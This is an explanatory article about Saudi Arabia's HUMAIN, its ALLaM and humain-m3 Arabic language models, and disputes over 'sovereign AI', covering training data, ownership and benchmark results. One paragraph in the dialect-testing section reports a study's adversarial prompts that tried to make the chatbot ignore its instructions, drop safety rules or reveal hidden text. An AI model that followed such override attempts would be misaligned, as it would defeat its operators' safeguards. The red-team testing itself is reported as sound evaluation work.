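# ALLaM and HUMAIN Chat: Saudi Arabia's Arabic Language Models and the Claim of Sovereign AI

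## What HUMAIN released, and three views of it

HUMAIN is a Saudi artificial intelligence company that builds data centres, sells cloud computing, develops language models and makes applications that run on them. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it on 12 May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its ALLaM models work in Arabic and English, and its main product for the public, the chatbot HUMAIN Chat, runs on one of them. HUMAIN describes this work as "sovereign AI". People use the phrase for AI under a country's own control, but they disagree about whether the country has to control the team that makes the model, the finished model, the data, the computers that run the model, or the chips inside those computers.

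Saudi Arabia's PIF launched HUMAIN the week President Trump visited Riyadh. OMalia (2025) emailed the news to a contact preparing for the trip. The email, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*, is now in the US government's register of foreign agents. At the Saudi-US Investment Forum that week, HUMAIN and American chip companies announced their first deals.

HUMAIN belonged to the PIF for its first year and a half. At the start of November 2026, the oil company Saudi Aramco took 49% and the PIF kept 51%. According to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and adding its own AI, computing and digital assets. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, so HUMAIN is still a state company, though it may not remain purely one. In September, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside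 investment* (Hancock, 2026) reported that the company was looking for outside money while the kingdom reined in its spending. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American technologist who has run HUMAIN since the launch, has talked of listing the shares in Riyadh and New York. The chairman is the Crown Prince, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *Momentum & AI*.

### What a language model is

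A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. During training, the program predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. The "34B" in ALLaM 34B means about 34 billion weights.

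A model's weights are data, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model (inference) or change it by training it further. The weights are "open" if the developer lets anyone download them.

Training a model from scratch, starting with random numbers, is expensive, so many developers take someone else's finished model, called the base model, and continue training it on large amounts of new text, for example in Arabic. A shorter round of training on good and bad answers then turns it into an assistant. Much of the argument over "sovereign" models is about how much credit and control go to the base model's makers and how much to the developers who trained it further.

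People across the Arab world write in Modern Standard Arabic but speak dialects that differ a lot from it and from each other, so a model can be good at formal prose but poor at understanding Moroccan or Gulf speakers.

### How ALLaM passed from SDAIA to HUMAIN

ALLaM is older than HUMAIN. It began at the National Center for AI, part of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government body in charge of data and AI policy. According to *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*, an article in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, SDAIA ran a pilot chat app in May 2023 and in 2024 developed versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights using Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta. IBM put ALLaM on its watsonx platform in May 2024, and Microsoft added it to Azure in September. In early 2025, a 7-billion-weight preview appeared on Hugging Face, the main public site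 for downloading models.

HUMAIN started with a good deal of existing state work when it launched in May 2025. It took over the ALLaM name and development project, though SDAIA stayed on as a collaborator. Wamda (2025) reported that HUMAIN also absorbed the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence that year.

Accounts differ on who built the next model, ALLaM 34B. In its launch release, HUMAIN (2025) credited more than 120 specialists who "built this model from the ground up", but also wrote that the model builds on SDAIA's earlier ones. Middle East AI News also reports that HUMAIN trained it from scratch. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, a paper that tested the model through the chatbot's web page, attributes the ALLaM family to SDAIA and describes HUMAIN as having "adopted" the 34B version. The paper's version seems more plausible because HUMAIN was fifteen weeks old when it released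 the chatbot, which is very little time to hire a team, collect "one of the largest Arabic datasets ever assembled" and train a model of this size. Much of the work, and many of the people, probably came from SDAIA. The model is a Saudi project whichever organization the team worked for.

### HUMAIN Chat

HUMAIN released its chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, on 25 August 2025 for the web, iPhone and Android. It can search the web before it answers. Users can type in Arabic or English, switch between the two mid-conversation, speak in one of several Arabic dialects, and share their conversations. By mid-2026 it could also remember things about its users, generate images and make greeting cards for Ramadan and Eid, according to *HUMAIN chat*, a listing on Product Hunt, a site where developers show off new software.

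All of this is common in chatbots. HUMAIN presented the service as distinctive for its model's knowledge of Arab and Islamic culture and for where it runs. The company hosts the service "end-to-end" on its own infrastructure in the kingdom and says it complies fully with the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), which governs how organisations collect, use and export personal data.

In its launch release, HUMAIN urged "every citizen" to try the app, saying that language models become "smarter and more capable" the more people use them. But use alone does not change a model's weights. Use improves the model only if the company keeps the conversations, or ratings of them, and later trains on them.

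At first, only people in Saudi Arabia could use HUMAIN Chat. HUMAIN promised to launch it in the rest of the Middle East and then worldwide "soon". The rollout was still under way about ten months later, when the Product Hunt launch post, copied in hunted.space's *HUMAIN chat*, included a request for feedback "as we roll it out across the Arabic-speaking world". It is unclear how many countries the app has properly reached since then, and the global launch still seems to be only planned.

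Usage figures are also scarce. Arab News' *Saudi AI firm Humain targets dual listing on Tadawul, NYSE* (2025) reports that Amin said in October 2025 that the app had 300,000 active users. That is respectable for a two-month-old app in a single country, since it is a little under 1% of Saudi Arabia's population of about 35 million. But it is less than 0.1% of the 400 million Arabic speakers HUMAIN says it built the app for. The figure also comes from the company and is more than a year old. In June 2026 the app had 162 ratings on Apple's App Store, averaging 4.6 out of 5, but Apple counts ratings separately for each country, so this is a poor guide to the total.

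The latest firm evidence of which model runs the app is HUMAIN's App Store listing, which still advertised ALLaM 34B in June 2026.

### humain-m3

On 3 September 2026 HUMAIN announced a second and much bigger Arabic model, humain-m3. HUMAIN commissioned it from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, which delivered it outside the ALLaM project, according to the announcement as carried by GDN Online. The model has 428 billion weights in a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of them for any given token, so it takes less computation to run than its size suggests. It is based on MiniMax's own open model, MiniMax-M3, and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. HUMAIN reported that humain-m3 had the highest average score on seven public Arabic benchmarks among the leading models it tested.

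HUMAIN aimed the announcement at developers and businesses rather than ordinary users of HUMAIN Chat. It offered the model as a research preview on HUMAIN Node, its platform for those customers, and planned to publish the weights in October under MiniMax's licence once safety training was finished. ALLaM continues alongside it. In July HUMAIN had also agreed to develop models jointly with the Canadian company Cohere. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models* called the agreement HUMAIN's first significant partnership of this kind for sovereign models.

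HUMAIN has a home-grown model in its chatbot and a much larger Chinese model on its developer platform, both under its own name. Opinions differ widely on whether this counts as a Saudi success.

### HUMAIN's own view

HUMAIN's argument begins with the complaint that models trained mainly on English, as most large models are, often miss the linguistic and cultural nuances of Arabic. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* opens with the same complaint. Collecting more Arabic is difficult because good text is "scarce, fragmented, and inconsistent", in the words of Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier*. A Saudi state company has a stronger reason to make the effort than a California company with customers everywhere, and it can call on people who know the material. HUMAIN says that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped to refine ALLaM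 34B.

Amin takes this beyond language. At the launch he said that "globally competitive technologies can be rooted in our own language, infrastructure, and values", and described the result as "built in Saudi Arabia by Saudi talent". According to EnterpriseAM's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin on Saudi’s AI transformation*, the company exists so that Saudi Arabia can build its own AI infrastructure and stop relying on other people's. HUMAIN set itself a higher standard in November 2026, when it promised to "own its entire stack", with everything "engineered, operated and built in the Kingdom" (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*).

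The complaint about neglect is a good one, and it would stand even if ALLaM were mediocre. But HUMAIN also says it is serving 2 billion Muslims as well as 400 million Arabic speakers. Most Muslims do not speak Arabic, so the larger number only makes sense as a claim about values. In the headline of its launch release, HUMAIN claims "the world's most advanced Arabic-first AI model", but in the text below it claims only the most advanced Arabic model "built in the Arab world", which is a far smaller field. Cohere verified this, and became HUMAIN's partner less than a year later.

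### Control without authorship

Another group would say that Amin is defending the wrong point. In their view, it hardly matters who made the original weights, as long as the country has a copy and can adapt it and run it domestically.

Chen Jing, a vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, made this case about humain-m3 to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), Chen said that Chinese firms used to sell finished products that foreign customers could barely customise, but now "MiniMax M3 has directly become the foundational model for overseas indigenous model development". Chen argued that the Saudi side gets infrastructure it can control, upgrade and fit closely to local needs, and that countries that came late to AI can have sovereign models at a manageable cost.

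The way these models run supports Chen on this point. Someone who uses a foreign chatbot over the internet depends on its owner, who can at any time raise the price, change the answers, read the traffic or cut off the service. A foreign developer can do none of this to a model file stored in a data centre in Riyadh. If MiniMax shut down, anyone with the humain-m3 weights could still run and retrain the model.

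HUMAIN itself seems to have moved considerably towards this position. Middle East AI News (2026) describes a plan for HUMAIN Node that treats models as interchangeable layers, so customers can swap them without changing their computing, data or security arrangements. If that works, the national origin of any one model will no longer matter much. The strategy is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the claim "built in Saudi Arabia by Saudi talent".

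Chen's interviewer, a Chinese state newspaper, has good reason to present Chinese models as a means to other countries' independence. In the same interview, Chen called the deal a shift towards exporting "technical standards and ecosystem capabilities". Countries do not usually export standards to make their customers more independent. The supplier cannot take back weights that a customer has already copied, but it can withhold later, better models.

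### The sceptics

Sceptics' main objection is that a country that needs a foreign base model for its best Arabic system, and foreign chips to run it, has replaced one dependence with two. They consider hosting the easy part of sovereignty, because the model and chips are harder to replace and still come from abroad.

Some of the evidence comes from Amin, who said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) that HUMAIN had given American officials detailed guarantees in order to get advanced chips, including a promise never to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Perhaps he would not have wanted Huawei's equipment anyway, but a company that clears its choice of suppliers with a foreign government is sovereign only in a limited sense. Less than a year later, HUMAIN announced a model from another Chinese company, MiniMax. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia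 taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes this as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its ties with China while also pursuing American partnerships. A defender would say this spreads the risk. A sceptic would reply that two suppliers protect a buyer only if each can replace the other, and MiniMax cannot replace Nvidia as a supplier of chips.

The other half of the sceptical case is about speech, and it would apply even if every chip and every weight were Saudi. The Crown Prince chairs the company that owns the chatbot. Amin has told Fast Company Middle East that HUMAIN works closely with policymakers so that technology and regulation advance together. Saudi courts have sent people to prison for what they wrote on social media. In that setting, "cultural alignment" and training a model to respect "our values" could mean teaching it how to talk about Ramadan, or teaching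 it to avoid discussing the royal family. Hosting the chatbot in the kingdom keeps conversations away from foreign companies and courts but puts them within reach of Saudi ones, so it doesn't help users who worry more about the Saudi state than about companies in California.

HUMAIN can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that every chatbot reflects its makers' values, and that Americans tend not to notice the American ones. The existence of limits therefore proves little. The more important questions are what the limits are, and whether they follow what Saudis and other Arabs believe or what their governments would like them to say.

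These views are partly compatible. ALLaM might handle Arabic very well and still avoid politics, and a borrowed base model might be secure even if the supply of chips is not. The views differ on who made the weights, whether the cultural alignment shows up when people test the models, and what, if anything, the American chips have to do with the models.

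## Who made the weights

HUMAIN says its specialists built ALLaM 34B "from the ground up". This is hard to check because HUMAIN launched the model as a closed service that outsiders could reach only through the chat page. The best evidence on how Saudi developers make these models is a paper from a year earlier, July 2024, before HUMAIN existed. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay et al., 2024) describes how a team at SDAIA's National Center for AI trained four models. Three of them, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, started as Meta's Llama 2. The fourth, also with 7 billion, started from random numbers.

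Borrowing saved money and electricity. It also let the team practise, since nobody can afford to try every idea in a full training run.

### How SDAIA taught Llama 2 Arabic

Llama 2 was poorly suited to Arabic text. Its tokenizer cuts text into tokens, using a vocabulary of letter strings that were common in a sample of text. That sample was mostly English, so common English words have a token each, while Arabic words often break up into single letters. If a letter is missing from the vocabulary, the tokenizer uses the bytes that computers store it as, which is two for an Arabic letter. The word *maktaba* (library) has five letters in Arabic script, so it could take five tokens, or in the worst case ten.

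As a result, training on the same text takes more computing, and the finished model needs more steps to write each word. Less text also fits into the model's context, the fixed number of tokens it can take into account at once.

Bari and colleagues trained a second tokenizer on Arabic and merged the two by adding every Arabic token that Llama 2 lacked. But a model also needs a vector for each token, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and Llama 2 had none for the new ones. The team could have filled these in at random. Instead they ran each new token through the old tokenizer and averaged the vectors of the pieces. If the old tokenizer cuts *maktaba* into five letters with vectors v₁ to v₅, the new token starts with:

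v(maktaba) = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅) / 5

Because of the byte fallback, there are always some old pieces to average. The average of five letters doesn't capture the meaning of "library", but the team found that the models learned much faster when they started from such averages than from random numbers.

The team then continued pretraining the 7B and 13B models on 1.2 trillion tokens, on top of the 2 trillion that Meta had used, and the 70B model on another 600 billion. A model can lose its English while it learns Arabic, so the team kept English at 55% of the mix, after trying six ratios in short runs. They also kept the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, at the low level where Meta had finished. When they tried raising it, the models' English usually got much worse.

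The team also started the from-scratch model on English, training it on 4 trillion tokens before adding Arabic, because small test models that started with both languages sometimes learned both slowly. It then got the same 1.2 trillion mixed tokens as the others, so the first three quarters of its training was in English. None of its weights came from Meta, but its developers copied Llama 2's architecture and settings.

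### How much of the text began as Arabic

SDAIA's team collected 540 billion tokens of Arabic, but only half of that was originally written in Arabic. The other half was English web pages, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia articles that the team had translated with its own software. Text originally written in Arabic makes up about 8% of the training data for the 7B and 13B models based on Llama 2 (270 billion of 3.2 trillion tokens), and an even smaller share for the other two models.

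| Model | Starting point | All training tokens | Natural Arabic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B and 13B | Llama 2 | 3.2 trillion | 270 billion | 8.4% |
| 70B | Llama 2 | 2.6 trillion | about 135 billion | 5.2% |
| 7B from scratch | Random numbers | 5.2 trillion | 270 billion | 5.2% |

These shares are approximate, since they leave out any Arabic in Meta's own data and the two tokenizers count tokens differently. Still, the model with the best claim to be Saudi from the start was trained on a smaller share of natural Arabic than two of the Llama conversions.

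Of the natural Arabic, 71% came from the web, 14% from news and 13% from books. The books, which covered literature, religion, law, culture and other subjects, are probably the richest source on Arab heritage. They amount to about 35 billion tokens, or 1% of what the 7B and 13B conversions trained on. Because Arabic was so scarce, the team removed only exact duplicates. Filtering out near-duplicates would have thrown away too much.

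Translation made technical sense because training ran more smoothly with the translated text and the models kept more of their English. But translation doesn't change what a text is about, so an American article about college applications is still about American colleges in Arabic. A model can learn a lot of Arabic vocabulary from such an article, but very little about Saudi customs, such as how a family arranges an engagement.

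These figures weaken the claim that a Saudi model is culturally authentic because it was trained mostly on Arabic. If the 2024 models answered in a distinctly Arab way, much of that probably came from later, smaller stages of training. But the figures don't make the models "only 8% Arab", because a model doesn't draw on all its training text equally for every question, and 270 billion tokens is still a huge amount of text.

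### Where the values came in

In the first of those stages, the team trained the models on sample requests paired with suitable responses. The collection first had 12 million samples, half in English and half in Arabic. A more strictly selected set half that size worked about as well. Local institutes and subject experts helped find Arabic sources on language, history and politics. Other language models wrote some of the samples, and software translated others from English. Bari and colleagues call the result "not human generated, but rather, human driven".

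The resulting models gave very short answers and had few guardrails. To fix that, the team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on sets of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. Training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the earlier model, which keeps the new one from drifting too far.

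The team collected 25,854 of these triplets, on subjects that included Middle Eastern culture, religion, human rights and illegal activities. People checked the accepted answers. The team then generated ten more answers to each prompt to use as rejected ones, which brought the total to about 245,000 after filtering. The extra triplets contain no new accepted answers, so the increase is less impressive than it sounds. The team did not verify that the rejected answers were worse, relying instead on the accepted ones being good enough to beat them nearly every time.

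This is the paper's best support for a claim of cultural alignment. A Saudi institution chose the difficult subjects and approved the answers by hand, and for ALLaM 34B HUMAIN says it brought in hundreds more experts and evaluators. But SDAIA applied this training to Meta's weights and could have applied it to any other developer's, so showing that ALLaM is culturally Saudi would reveal little about where its weights came from.

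### Where ALLaM 34B came from

None of the four models in the 2024 paper has 34 billion weights, as the model behind HUMAIN Chat does, so the paper can't show where that model came from. News outlets have mostly repeated HUMAIN's account. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had "trained and launched" the model. Arab News called developing it HUMAIN's "first major challenge" and contrasted this with "adapting foreign technologies".

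The main source for the opposite account, that HUMAIN "adopted" the model from SDAIA, is *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*. Its author is based in Riyadh and may well know people on the project. But the paper is weaker evidence on this point than it looks, because it lists a 34B model in SDAIA's series and cites the 2024 paper for it, which includes no such model.

In a September 2026 interview with the news site Semafor, Amin described trying "to create from scratch an Arabic large language model" and said that "when we created Allam" the team used about 4,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training (Martin, 2026, *The 'Switzerland' of AI*). That is about four times the most that SDAIA's team had in 2024, which suggests a new, larger training run rather than an old model with a new name.

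The model's size also fits Amin's account. Meta released the general-purpose Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, so ALLaM 34B can't be another conversion of one of those models. It could still have started from another company's model, such as Yi-34B from the Chinese company 01.AI, which was openly available and about the right size.

The training data look much less new. Arab News reports that ALLaM 34B was trained on more than 500 billion Arabic tokens and calls this the largest Arabic dataset ever used. SDAIA already had 540 billion Arabic tokens in 2024. The simplest explanation is that ALLaM 34B was trained mostly on SDAIA's collection, perhaps with some additions. In that case, much of its Arabic was probably also translated from English.

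"From the ground up" may therefore be true in the sense that the developers started with random weights. But it is misleading as a description of HUMAIN's own work, because SDAIA had gathered a huge dataset and worked out a training recipe before the company existed. A technical report that named the starting weights and the training dates would clear this up. Releasing the weights would also clear it up, because researchers could then compare them with those of other models.

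Later versions of ALLaM may be harder to describe as purely Saudi. Amin told Martin that an American company, Reflection AI, is teaching HUMAIN's team how to "tune, optimize, and improve" the model.

### How MiniMax made humain-m3

The origin of humain-m3 is much clearer. In the title of its press release, HUMAIN (2026) described the model as "Developed by MiniMax".

Its base, MiniMax-M3, has a mixture-of-experts design. Many of M3's weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. M3 uses about 23 billion of its 428 billion weights, or around 5%, for any one token, according to Hugging Face's *MiniMax M3*, a page that describes the model for developers. It therefore probably needs less computation per token than ALLaM 34B. But the next token may go to different experts, so the operator has to keep all the weights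 in memory, which takes more than 850 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

MiniMax released M3 in June 2026, and humain-m3 followed three months later. Accounts differ on who did the trillion tokens of Arabic training in between. LLM Reference, a website that tracks models, credits HUMAIN. In Chen Jing's description for Liu, MiniMax provided the "core tech framework and initial model weights", which also leaves room for HUMAIN to have done the training. But according to the announcement carried by GDN Online, HUMAIN commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it. A year earlier HUMAIN had praised its own 120 specialists at length, and it would surely have mentioned them again if they had done the training. MiniMax probably did most or all of it, while HUMAIN paid and perhaps supplied some of the text.

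HUMAIN describes the trillion tokens as "Arabic-native". If that means text originally written in Arabic, the Chinese-built model trained on nearly four times as much as any of SDAIA's 2024 models. Some of the difference could come from the tokenizer, since one that cuts Arabic into smaller pieces produces more tokens from the same text. It is also unclear where the extra Arabic came from, given how hard SDAIA had to work to gather 270 billion tokens. Even so, humain-m3 may have trained on more original Arabic text than the models its Saudi owners made themselves.

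HUMAIN plans to publish the weights under the MiniMax Community License, which is more restrictive than "open" suggests. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, the terms for M3 allow free non-commercial use, but commercial users must prominently display "Built with MiniMax M3". Commercial users with less than $20 million in annual revenue must also notify MiniMax once, while those above $20 million need its written authorization in advance. NVIDIA's developer page, *minimaxai / minimax-m3*, lists the model as ready for non-commercial use only.

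If the same terms apply to humain-m3, a student in Jeddah could use it freely, but a large Saudi bank would have to ask MiniMax, a Chinese company, for permission. HUMAIN presumably has its own agreement with MiniMax, which might also cover customers who use the model through HUMAIN Node. A company that wanted to download and run the weights itself would probably have to deal with MiniMax.

HUMAIN doesn't seem to have released the weights yet, despite its October target, and LLM Reference lists them as "Not released". For now, developers outside HUMAIN and MiniMax depend on HUMAIN's platform for access to the model.

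### The three-trillion-parameter model

According to Alhamawi, HUMAIN promised in November that the "world's largest open-weight model", with 3 trillion parameters (weights), would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. Readers could easily assume that HUMAIN had made the model, especially since the company promised on the same occasion to "own its entire stack".

It is more likely to be Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. According to *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot described it in July as the largest open-weight system in the world. Ten days later Moonshot put the full weights on Hugging Face (Baba Aissa, *C'est parti*, 2026), so HUMAIN could host the model without building a comparable one. The size and the description both fit, though neither company is known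 to have confirmed the connection.

HUMAIN has other partners that might supply a model. In August the French developer Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with it on sovereign AI. It seems very unlikely that HUMAIN itself had trained the world's largest open model by December. In September Amin told Martin that nobody in the Middle East could yet claim to have built a state-of-the-art frontier model, and he contrasted ALLaM's 4,000 GPUs with the hundreds of thousands at OpenAI.

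A "stack" is all the layers behind an AI service, from data centres and chips to cloud software, models and applications. If the December model is Kimi K3, HUMAIN can own the data centre, the platform and a copy of the weights. It can truthfully say that it operates the service in the kingdom, but not that it built everything there, because Moonshot's engineers would have done the hardest part of building the model in China.

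### Whether holding the weights is enough

In reply, Amin argues that HUMAIN can control models it did not make. He told Martin that "short term, my open-weight models are the strategy to guarantee sovereignty", and that they give HUMAIN an answer to any geopolitical scenario.

Access to a foreign AI service can disappear quickly. The American company Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, and within days a US export-control order forced it to suspend access, according to *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Access returned in July, after less than three weeks. The article also cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, that found the number of sovereign AI projects training open-weight models locally had more than doubled since late 2024.

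SDAIA's work on Llama 2 supports Amin too. Saudi researchers took a foreign model that could barely process Arabic and changed its vocabulary, knowledge and behaviour without needing Meta's help. That is a meaningful kind of control, but a developer that adapts other people's models has to repeat the work with each new generation. By the time SDAIA published its paper, Meta had released Llama 3, which beat ALLaM on most of the paper's English tests.

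The case is weaker for humain-m3, because MiniMax seems to have done the adapting. Having the file protects HUMAIN from being cut off, but changing how a 428-billion-weight model behaves takes people who know how to train it. Amin named computing power and scientists with that know-how as the two big constraints on building frontier models. HUMAIN may well have such people, particularly if it inherited SDAIA's team. The case would be much more convincing if they trained the next version of humain-m3 themselves.

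## Whether the cultural alignment shows in tests

"Culturally aligned" can mean that a model writes good Arabic, including the dialects people speak at home, that it knows a lot about the region and Islam, or that its answers respect local norms. In Saudi Arabia, respecting local norms is hard to separate from respecting the state's limits on speech. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single score can't show whether it is culturally aligned.

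Because ALLaM 34B is closed, most researchers have tested HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, which has about a fifth as many weights. Its results probably understate what the 34B model can do, since larger models usually contain more knowledge.

### Dialects

*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* seems to be the only detailed study of the model. In it, Omer Nacar of the NAMAA Community in Riyadh put 23 prompts to HUMAIN Chat in August 2025, five times each, which produced 115 replies. The prompts covered formal Arabic, five dialects, mixed Arabic and English, facts, reasoning, writing, and attempts to trick the model. Three AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) marked each reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, following instructions, safety and, where relevant, use of the right dialect. The overall score was the average of these marks.

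The scores were high. Writing tasks such as formal letters averaged 4.92, as did code-switching, where the user mixes languages or types Arabic in Latin letters. Knowledge scored 4.77, Modern Standard Arabic 4.74, reasoning 4.64 and safety 4.54. Dialect scored lower, at 4.21.

The sample replies are more informative than the scores. They show that the model understood the dialects but didn't talk like someone who speaks them. It often answered a weather question in Najdi, the dialect of the Riyadh area, with an accurate report in English. A question in Hijazi, from the west of the country, about what was new in Jeddah got a long bulletin in formal Arabic, with sections on security and real estate. The model often responded to a casual Egyptian "how's it going, my friend?" by introducing itself as a language model.

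The dialect scores are inconsistent with these replies and with each other. In the paper's heat map, Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian get about 3.8 overall, Moroccan 3.3 and Levantine 2.73, all below the dialect average of 4.21 in the paper's table. The judges also gave Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian perfect marks for dialect fidelity, although the replies Nacar describes were in English or formal Arabic. Either those replies were unusual or the judges were marking something other than dialect fidelity.

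The scores for the adversarial prompts are also odd. These prompts tried to make the model ignore its instructions, drop its safety rules or reveal hidden text, and all three groups scored exactly 4.20, with no variation. Four 5s and one 1 average to 4.20, so the judges may have given each refusal a 5 on every criterion except one, either following instructions or using a dialect, though nobody had asked for a dialect. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't give the separate marks. If it is right, ALLaM resisted every attempt and the scoring made it look worse than it was.

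The bigger problem is that the study used only 23 prompts. Repeating them shows how consistent the replies are but doesn't add new questions, so the narrow confidence intervals overstate the precision of the results. Nacar also didn't test any other model on the prompts, and GPT-5 might also have scored 4.9, or higher. The study usefully describes how HUMAIN Chat behaved at launch, but it can't support the paper's conclusion that the model is ready for "real-world deployment".

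The small ALLaM has been compared with other models, and it does fairly well on dialect. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri et al., 2026) presents 3,471 short conversations from 13 Arab countries, each in both formal Arabic and the local dialect. Models had to continue a conversation in a given dialect, and software then identified the dialect of the reply. ALLaM-7B used the right dialect 36% of the time, compared with 21% for the next best small Arabic model, 45% for GPT-5 and 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

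ALLaM-7B was also the best small model at translating into dialect, scoring 3.4 out of 5 against GPT-5's 4.5. GPT-5 was the judge and rated its own translations above those of the native speakers (3.9), so the real gap may be smaller.

The small model, ALLaM-7B, seems less weak in Moroccan Arabic than Nacar's results suggest. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), human raters gave it 2.85 out of 5, the third-highest score among the open models. Two versions of Atlas-Chat, a model family built specifically for Moroccan Arabic, scored 3.32 and 2.97.

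A Saudi company has its best chance of beating everyone on Saudi dialect. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) uses 31 questions about Saudi expressions and customs, written by native speakers. One includes a phrase for telling someone to dash to the shop, which literally means "blue the grocery and come". Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 scored between 43% and 53%, partly because the team revised or dropped questions that a trial model answered perfectly. The team didn't test ALLaM but published the questions and marking schemes, so HUMAIN could easily run the test.

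### What Cohere verified

The launch claim that Cohere verified is based on MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In its launch release, HUMAIN doesn't give a score, name the models that ALLaM 34B beat or say which version of MMLU Cohere used. HUMAIN advertises the result as an "independent benchmark" on its web page *Powering the Next Generation of AI*. Cohere doesn't seem to have published anything about the result.

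"Built in the Arab world" excludes models from OpenAI, Google and Cohere, which already had its own Arabic model. The main rivals left are Jais and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates and Fanar from Qatar. ALLaM 34B may well have beaten them, and Cohere had little reason to flatter a competitor in 2025, before the two companies became partners. But nobody can repeat the test without knowing what it was. MMLU also began as an English test with subjects such as American history, so a high score in Arabic is weak evidence of cultural knowledge.

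Stanford University's leaderboard is much more transparent, since it publishes every question and reply. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry ran leading models on seven public Arabic tests in *HELM Arabic*. The open models trained specifically for Arabic, including ALLaM, did worse as a group than the general ones. The best open model was a version of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an average score of 0.786 out of 1.

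This is weak evidence about HUMAIN Chat, because the Arabic models tested were all more than a year old and ALLaM 34B isn't open. Middle East AI News' *Stanford, Arabic.AI launch Arabic Enterprise AI benchmark* reports the same pattern in a 2026 follow-up on business tasks, which tested the same models. The top model on both leaderboards came from Arabic.AI, which helped Stanford produce them. Stanford also corrected a bug in HELM Arabic in June 2026, which changed some scores slightly.

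One of the seven tests, AraTrust, is about safety. Mai and colleagues describe it as a mix of direct attacks, indirect attacks and harmless requests with sensitive words, which would catch models that refuse too readily. AraTrust's creators describe it more broadly, as a multiple-choice test of trustworthiness in areas such as truthfulness, privacy and offensive language. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports a score of 84.1% for ALLaM-7B. That is decent, but picking the most responsible answer from a list is easier than writing one.

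### humain-m3 and the exam questions

Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* reported in September 2026 that humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests, according to HUMAIN's figures. Wallstreetcn reports that it came first on five of the seven, and that Claude Opus 5 averaged 87.34% and GPT-5.6 Sol 87.30%. MiniMax-M3, the model humain-m3 was built on, scored about 80.3%.

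The two-point lead over Claude and GPT is small, especially in a test that the winner published. The nine-point gain over MiniMax-M3 is more impressive, because the Arabic training removed nearly half of the model's errors. But some of that gain could come from memorization, since the tests are public and copies of the questions may have been among the trillion tokens of Arabic that the model trained on.

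Many public Arabic tests rely on exam questions. The best known, ArabicMMLU, has 14,575 questions from school exams in eight Arab countries. A good score shows that a model handles formal Arabic well and can answer questions on what Arab schools teach. This is useful evidence because much of a model's training text may have been translated from English. But school exams seldom cover social customs, such as how to respond when a host insists on another cup of coffee.

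The table shows how much the results depend on the choice of test. The results for ArabicMMLU, PalmX and ArabCulture come from *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, and the other two come from studies discussed below.

| Test | What it covers | ALLaM-7B | A comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi-Alignment | Saudi norms and facts | 81.8% | GPT-4: 83.3% |
| PalmX | Arab and Islamic culture | 76.8% | Jais-2-8B: 79.0% |
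| ArabicMMLU | School exams | 72.5% | Jais-2-8B: 74.0% |
| IslamicMMLU | Quran, hadith and Islamic law | 59.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 93.8% |
| ArabCulture | Everyday customs in 13 countries | 35.8% | Jais-2-8B: 68.9% |

ALLaM-7B and Jais-2-8B score nearly the same on school exams, but Jais scores almost twice as high on ArabCulture, a test of everyday customs. The test gives three options for each situation, so guessing would score 33%. HUMAIN's website lists the paper that introduced ArabCulture as part of its "strong scientific foundation".

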